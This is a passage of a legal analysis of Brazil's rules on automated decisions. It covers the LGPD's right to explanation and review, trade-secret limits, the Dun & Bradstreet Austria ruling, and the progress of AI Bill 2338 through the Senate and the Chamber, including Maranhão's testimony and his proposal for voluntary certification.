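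Maranhão's co-authored works support Monteiro's position. The 2021 survey says that the LGPD includes "a form of" the right to explanation, while the 2023 article simply lists it among the safeguards in Article 20. Everyone accepts that controllers owe some information on request, and the disagreement is only about whether the applicant can learn what mattered in her own case.

The purpose of the right supports the view that a loan applicant can obtain an explanation of her own case. A leaflet listing income, debt and payment history as the factors the bank considers would not help her decide whether to seek a review. The statute also refers to the criteria used for "the automated decision", and the singular suggests an explanation of her case, although a bank could reply that the same criteria apply to everyone. A later bill states the right more clearly, but this is weak evidence that the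 current law does not grant it, since legislatures often spell out what an earlier law left uncertain.

The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar question in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the GDPR entitles a person in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

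The Court's reasoning is close to Maranhão's, since it treated the explanation as something people need in order to contest a decision. Its suggestion about different data also supports the use of counterfactuals, but these can mislead when they change only one fact at a time. In the invented credit example, the applicant's score would stay at 560 if the bank changed only her income or only her debt. The bank could truthfully report both results and leave her thinking that neither fact mattered, so it has to test changes in combination to give a useful answer.

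### Trade secrets

Trade secrets limit what an applicant can learn, even under Monteiro's argument from transparency, because the LGPD's definition of transparency contains the same trade secret exception as Article 20. The Superior Court of Justice had already ruled in 2014 that consumers could ask which personal information had gone into a credit score and where it came from, but that companies did not have to disclose their formulas.

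That line still allows a useful explanation. The invented bank could tell the applicant that she needed both a stable income and low debt without revealing how it weighs everything else. A competitor might reconstruct part of the model from thousands of such answers, but one customer's answer reveals very little. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to withhold the code but not the grounds for a refusal.

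Almada and Maranhão point out that if a company invokes secrecy and the ANPD audits it, the auditors would still have to work through the technical factors, so access to the secret would not end the opacity. The ANPD can also demand a data protection impact report, in which the controller must map the risks of its processing. Outside investigators can sometimes find faults even when a model's parameters are hidden, though the work is laborious and secrecy can limit it.

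Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that deny access as a rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The judgment does not bind Brazil, but nothing in the LGPD lets a company decide for itself what counts as a secret. A Brazilian judge could examine the material confidentially and order the bank to disclose only what the applicant needs to contest the bank's refusal.

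## From data protection to the artificial intelligence bills

Almada and Maranhão conclude in their 2023 article that data protection law is necessary for regulating AI but not sufficient. Article 20 leaves out partly automated decisions and does little for groups harmed by a biased system, and the LGPD leaves companies to weigh fundamental rights against one another. A separate AI law could address these gaps, and Congress has had bills on the subject since 2019.

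### From Bill 21/2020 to the Commission of Jurists

The Chamber of Deputies passed Deputy Eduardo Bismarck's Bill 21/2020 in September 2021. *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*, the Senate's official file on the bill, describes its contents as "foundations, principles and guidelines". The bill would have let people learn that they were talking to an AI system and who operated it. Where the system posed a significant risk to fundamental rights, they could also have learned the general criteria behind it. The bill included no right to have a decision reviewed, so it would have added almost nothing to a rejected borrower's existing rights under Article 20.

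In 2022 the Senate set up the Commission of Jurists to draft a replacement for this bill and two others. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur. Maranhão and Bruno Bioni, the founding director of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, were members.

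The commission then held public hearings. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the verbatim record, lists Maranhão as moderator of a 12 May panel on the attributes of trustworthy AI: safety, accuracy, transparency, traceability and monitoring. Claudia Lima Marques and Clara Iglesias led a separate panel that afternoon on explanation, review and human intervention. Maranhão's panel dealt with how developers should build systems, so its subject is little evidence of what he wanted a rejected applicant to be able to demand.

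Citing research by the think tank InternetLab, Jamila Venturini of the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales told the commission that morning that an algorithm had decided who in Brazil would receive emergency payments during the pandemic. Rejected applicants had no human review or administrative appeal, and their claims overloaded the courts. Article 20 was in force for part of that period, but its right to request review does little for applicants if the agency has no procedure for reviewing decisions.

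The commission delivered its draft in December 2022, and Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it as Bill 2338 in May 2023. The bill's clauses on explanation and review are the commission's collective work.

### What Bill 2338 would add to Article 20

Article 8 of the original bill let anyone affected by an AI system ask for an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction. The answer had to include the main factors behind the specific result and how far the system had contributed to it. The company had 15 days to reply and could extend the deadline once by another 15 days.

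Article 9 let people contest a result and ask for its review if it had relevant legal effects or significantly affected their interests. Article 10 let them ask for a human to intervene or do the review. If a decision was hard to reverse or endangered someone's life or physical safety, Article 11 required a human to make the final decision even if nobody asked.

These articles would have settled the argument over whether an applicant can learn what mattered in her own case. They would also have restored the human review that Congress failed to bring back in 2019, except where the company could prove it was impossible. The company would then have needed another effective way to reconsider the decision. Companies might have tried to widen the exception by arguing, as Vinicius Poit did in 2019, that humans cannot review some algorithms.

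Article 9 would have given the freelance translator, whom the bank wrongly treats as having an unstable income, a more specific right. It allowed people to contest inferences that did not properly consider their individual characteristics or that came from statistically unreliable methods. She could have used the first ground against a rule that treats all freelancers alike, without having to find an error in her data.

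| | Article 20 of the LGPD | Bill 2338 as introduced, 2023 | Bill 2338 as the Senate passed it, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the rights | The data subject | Any person an AI system affects | People and groups that a high-risk AI system affects |
| What they cover | Solely automated decisions, including profiles | Decisions, recommendations and predictions | Decisions, recommendations and predictions |
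| What triggers review | An effect on the person's interests | Relevant legal effects or a significant impact | The system's classification as high-risk |
| Human reviewer | Not specified | On request, unless proven impossible | Yes, allowing for context, risk and the state of technology |

The move from data subjects to affected people matters when a system uses no personal data. If a city's software cuts a bus route based on passenger totals, Article 20 does not apply, but the passengers who depended on the route could claim that the system affected them.

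The word "recommendation" closes a larger gap because it covers the advice software gives a loan officer. Under the original bill, the applicant could have contested that advice as well as her score, so the bank could not have avoided review by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended.

The bill required a more significant impact for a review than Article 20 does. A shopper who lost a discount could have asked for an explanation under the bill, but might not have been able to show enough impact for a review. She could still have requested a review under Article 20, because Article 44 of the bill preserved rights under other laws.

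The Senate's version keeps the wide range of results but limits explanation, contestation and human review to high-risk systems. Job applicants fare better than borrowers under this limit, because recruitment is on the high-risk list and credit scoring no longer is. Credit scoring was on the original list, and Mendes mentioned it as a comparatively risky use when she presented the bill to senators in October 2023, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023). The Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, had removed it by June 2024.

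At a hearing on 2 July, Paula Guedes, a researcher representing the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, asked for credit scoring to be returned to the high-risk list, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). She argued that people need credit to exercise many other rights, and that scoring can discriminate. The text that the Senate passed in December does not list credit scoring as high-risk, although it allows regulators to update the list. Unless they add it, a borrower rejected by software will have to rely on Article 20, which does not guarantee review by a human.

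The Senate's text goes further on collective harm, because it gives rights to affected groups as well as individuals. Both versions also take some choices about fundamental rights away from companies by prohibiting certain uses. However, companies still assess the impact of their own high-risk systems, so they continue to make many of the judgments that worried Almada and Maranhão.

### Where the bill stands

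The Senate approved its substitute text on 10 December 2024 and shelved Bill 21/2020 as a result, according to Senado Federal. It sent the new text to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). In April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a 33-member special committee to examine it (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) lists Luísa Canziani as president and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, and schedules public hearings from June to September.

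Ribeiro's report took much longer. It was still in preparation in June 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate before going ahead. He had a practical reason to seek one, since under the Constitution any amendments by the Chamber would go back to the Senate. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after that year's elections.

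On 1 October 2026 the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). In late November Lourenço (2026) still described Ribeiro as rapporteur in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, and said that he favoured looser obligations for companies. The article is openly critical of him, but if it is right about his position, the Chamber may narrow the two rights further.

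A smaller bill could give borrowers a right to human review of automated decisions sooner. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate proposal on consumers and AI that includes this right, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). It could cover borrowers because Brazilian courts already treat bank customers as consumers. The proposal still had to get through the rest of Congress.

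### What Maranhão told the Senate

Maranhão's testimony on Bill 2338 was mainly about investment. On 17 October 2023 he told the Senate's temporary committee on AI that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, had changed the market. Some companies now supplied computing power, experts and data, others built or adapted the large models, and the rest applied them. Building a foundation model cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He asked whether Brazil wanted only to apply other countries' models, and thought it could lead in Portuguese-language models.

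Maranhão said that neither Bill 21/2020 nor Bill 2338 dealt with the institutional obstacles to investment. He proposed more flexible public procurement, money from existing public funds, and easier cooperation between universities and industry. He also said the commission had discussed such rules but left them out of its draft.

Maranhão returned to the subject on 2 July 2024, when he said he had pressed the commission hard for a chapter on investment. An earlier draft by the Senate committee had listed 11 measures to promote innovation, but the current one had only three, mostly for small companies and for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products. He wanted binding rules or a deadline for the government to issue them. He overstated slightly when he said the original bill contained no investment rules, because in 2023 he had pointed to its article on sandboxes as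 a start.

This is a reasonable complaint about industrial policy, and it doesn't conflict with the two rights. Maranhão described restrictions and governance as only part of regulation. Congress can also promote investment through other laws, which can pass or fail regardless of whether a borrower has a right to an explanation. Lourenço reports that in February 2026 Motta put Ribeiro in charge of a government bill offering tax breaks for data centres, originally estimated to cost R$7.2 billion over 2026 to 2028.

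Maranhão's account of the market raises a problem for explanation that he didn't pursue. If a Brazilian bank adapts a foreign company's model, the bank owes the applicant an explanation but may not know how the model works. In 2023 he mentioned that foundation models might affect the relationship between suppliers, operators and users, but he did not consider this issue crucial. It may well be crucial for explanation, since the bank can pass on only what its supplier tells it.

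Maranhão proposed that Brazil's Diffuse Rights Fund, which pays for projects that repair harm to the public, finance AI that reduces the information gap between consumers and companies. Such a tool might help applicants directly by checking a bank's explanation against thousands of other customers' results and finding a pattern that no single applicant could see.

### Rights or a seal

Maranhão criticised the bill's structure more sharply in slides for a Senate seminar, *Estado, Direito e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (2024). He listed three "vices" that regulation inherits from the modern state: it comes from outside, it imposes expectations about how people should behave, and it does so in the name of individual rights. He also pointed to other sources of binding rules, including international contracts, certification bodies and the terms of digital platforms.

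He presented Bill 2338 as an example of the traditional model. He said it imposes risk-management rules across the economy, under threat of penalties, in the name of a list of rights that affected people hold against suppliers and operators. He asked how such a law would create real commitment to responsible practices, and proposed instead voluntary private certification, validated by the state and carrying a "responsible AI" seal, alongside rules to encourage investment.

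The slides are brief, so the reasoning here is partly guesswork. A company that fears a fine may do the minimum and document it well, whereas one that wants a seal to attract customers has a reason to keep its standards up. Industry standards can also change faster than law. At the July 2024 hearing, Marcos Ferrari, representing the telecoms companies, said that his sector needs about four months to write its own rule, while some regulators take more than two years to approve one.

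The description of the bill is somewhat unfair. Thiago Sombra, another member of the commission, told the October 2023 hearing that the bill followed a co-regulation model, which left companies to assess the impact of their own systems. The original text also allowed them to write codes of good practice, and adopting one would count in their favour if they later faced a penalty. Companies would therefore have had a good deal of freedom in how they managed risk, but they would still have had to respect the rights of the people affected.

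Mendes and Bioni had defended those rights at the same 2023 hearing. Mendes said that people need to understand the criteria by which a system judges them, and that the law must provide ways to correct the system's errors. Bioni argued that a principle such as non-discrimination is useless unless the law also establishes workable rights, including a right to explanation. Guedes argued in July 2024 that private codes of conduct no longer prevented enough harm. Her objection applies to any voluntary scheme, though she was not answering Maranhão. She also recalled that opponents of Brazil's consumer code had predicted in the early 1990s that it would hold the country back.

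Wagner Meira Júnior, a computer science professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, was more doubtful that companies could comply. According to Senado Federal, he told the July hearing that AI systems change constantly, sometimes with several new versions a day. The draft called for "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information, and he thought people would dispute what each word meant. An explanation that satisfies one person may mean nothing to another, and a detailed one may reveal intellectual property or other people's data. He feared that supervising and explaining a system could cost more than running it.

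His point about changing versions is easier to answer for an individual explanation than for a general audit. The applicant asks about one past decision, so the bank needs to keep her data and the version of the model that assessed her, but doesn't have to explain later versions. At the same hearing, Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil, a group that monitors public bodies, gave a partial answer on intelligibility. She said that a developer who can explain a product to a buyer or an investor should be able to explain it to the people it affects. But an applicant wants to know why the product rejected her, which is often harder to explain to her than it is to tell a buyer whether the product works in general.

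Constant updates are a bigger problem for certification. A certifier who approves a model in March may know little about the one the bank is using in June, unless the scheme requires new tests after each important change.

Even a well-run certification scheme would serve a different purpose from Article 20, which lets people request review of automated decisions. Suppose a certified lender handles 100,000 applications a year and its software wrongly rejects 1% of them, a rate the certifier considers acceptable. Each year, 1,000 people would still need someone to reopen their cases. If the scheme is voluntary, the lenders with the worst systems are the least likely to join.

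Certification could still do things that individual requests cannot. A certifier could compare refusal rates between groups, check whether the bank's explanations accurately describe its model, and inspect trade secrets in confidence. Certification might also get the applicant a human reviewer without a new law. If the seal required human review and the bank advertised the seal, she could argue that the bank had to provide it, because Brazil's consumer code holds companies to sufficiently precise advertising. She would have to persuade a court that a logo on a website was precise enough.

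Maranhão calls his proposal an "alternative or preparatory" form of regulation. If certification prepared the ground for the bill, the applicant would get the bill's rights later. If it replaced the bill, she would keep her rights under Article 20, which his slides do not criticise, but would have no new right to challenge the software's advice to a loan officer. The GDPR uses certification alongside binding rules. Under its Article 42, certification is voluntary and does not reduce a company's responsibility to comply with the law.

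Much would depend on the conditions for state validation, which the slides don't specify. The lender would normally pay its certifier and could switch to a more lenient one, while the applicant would have no say. The state could recognise only schemes that give rejected applicants an explanation of their own case, a deadline for the review and a reviewer who can reverse the decision. If the state checked only how lenders manage risk, a bank could ignore every request for review and still keep its seal.
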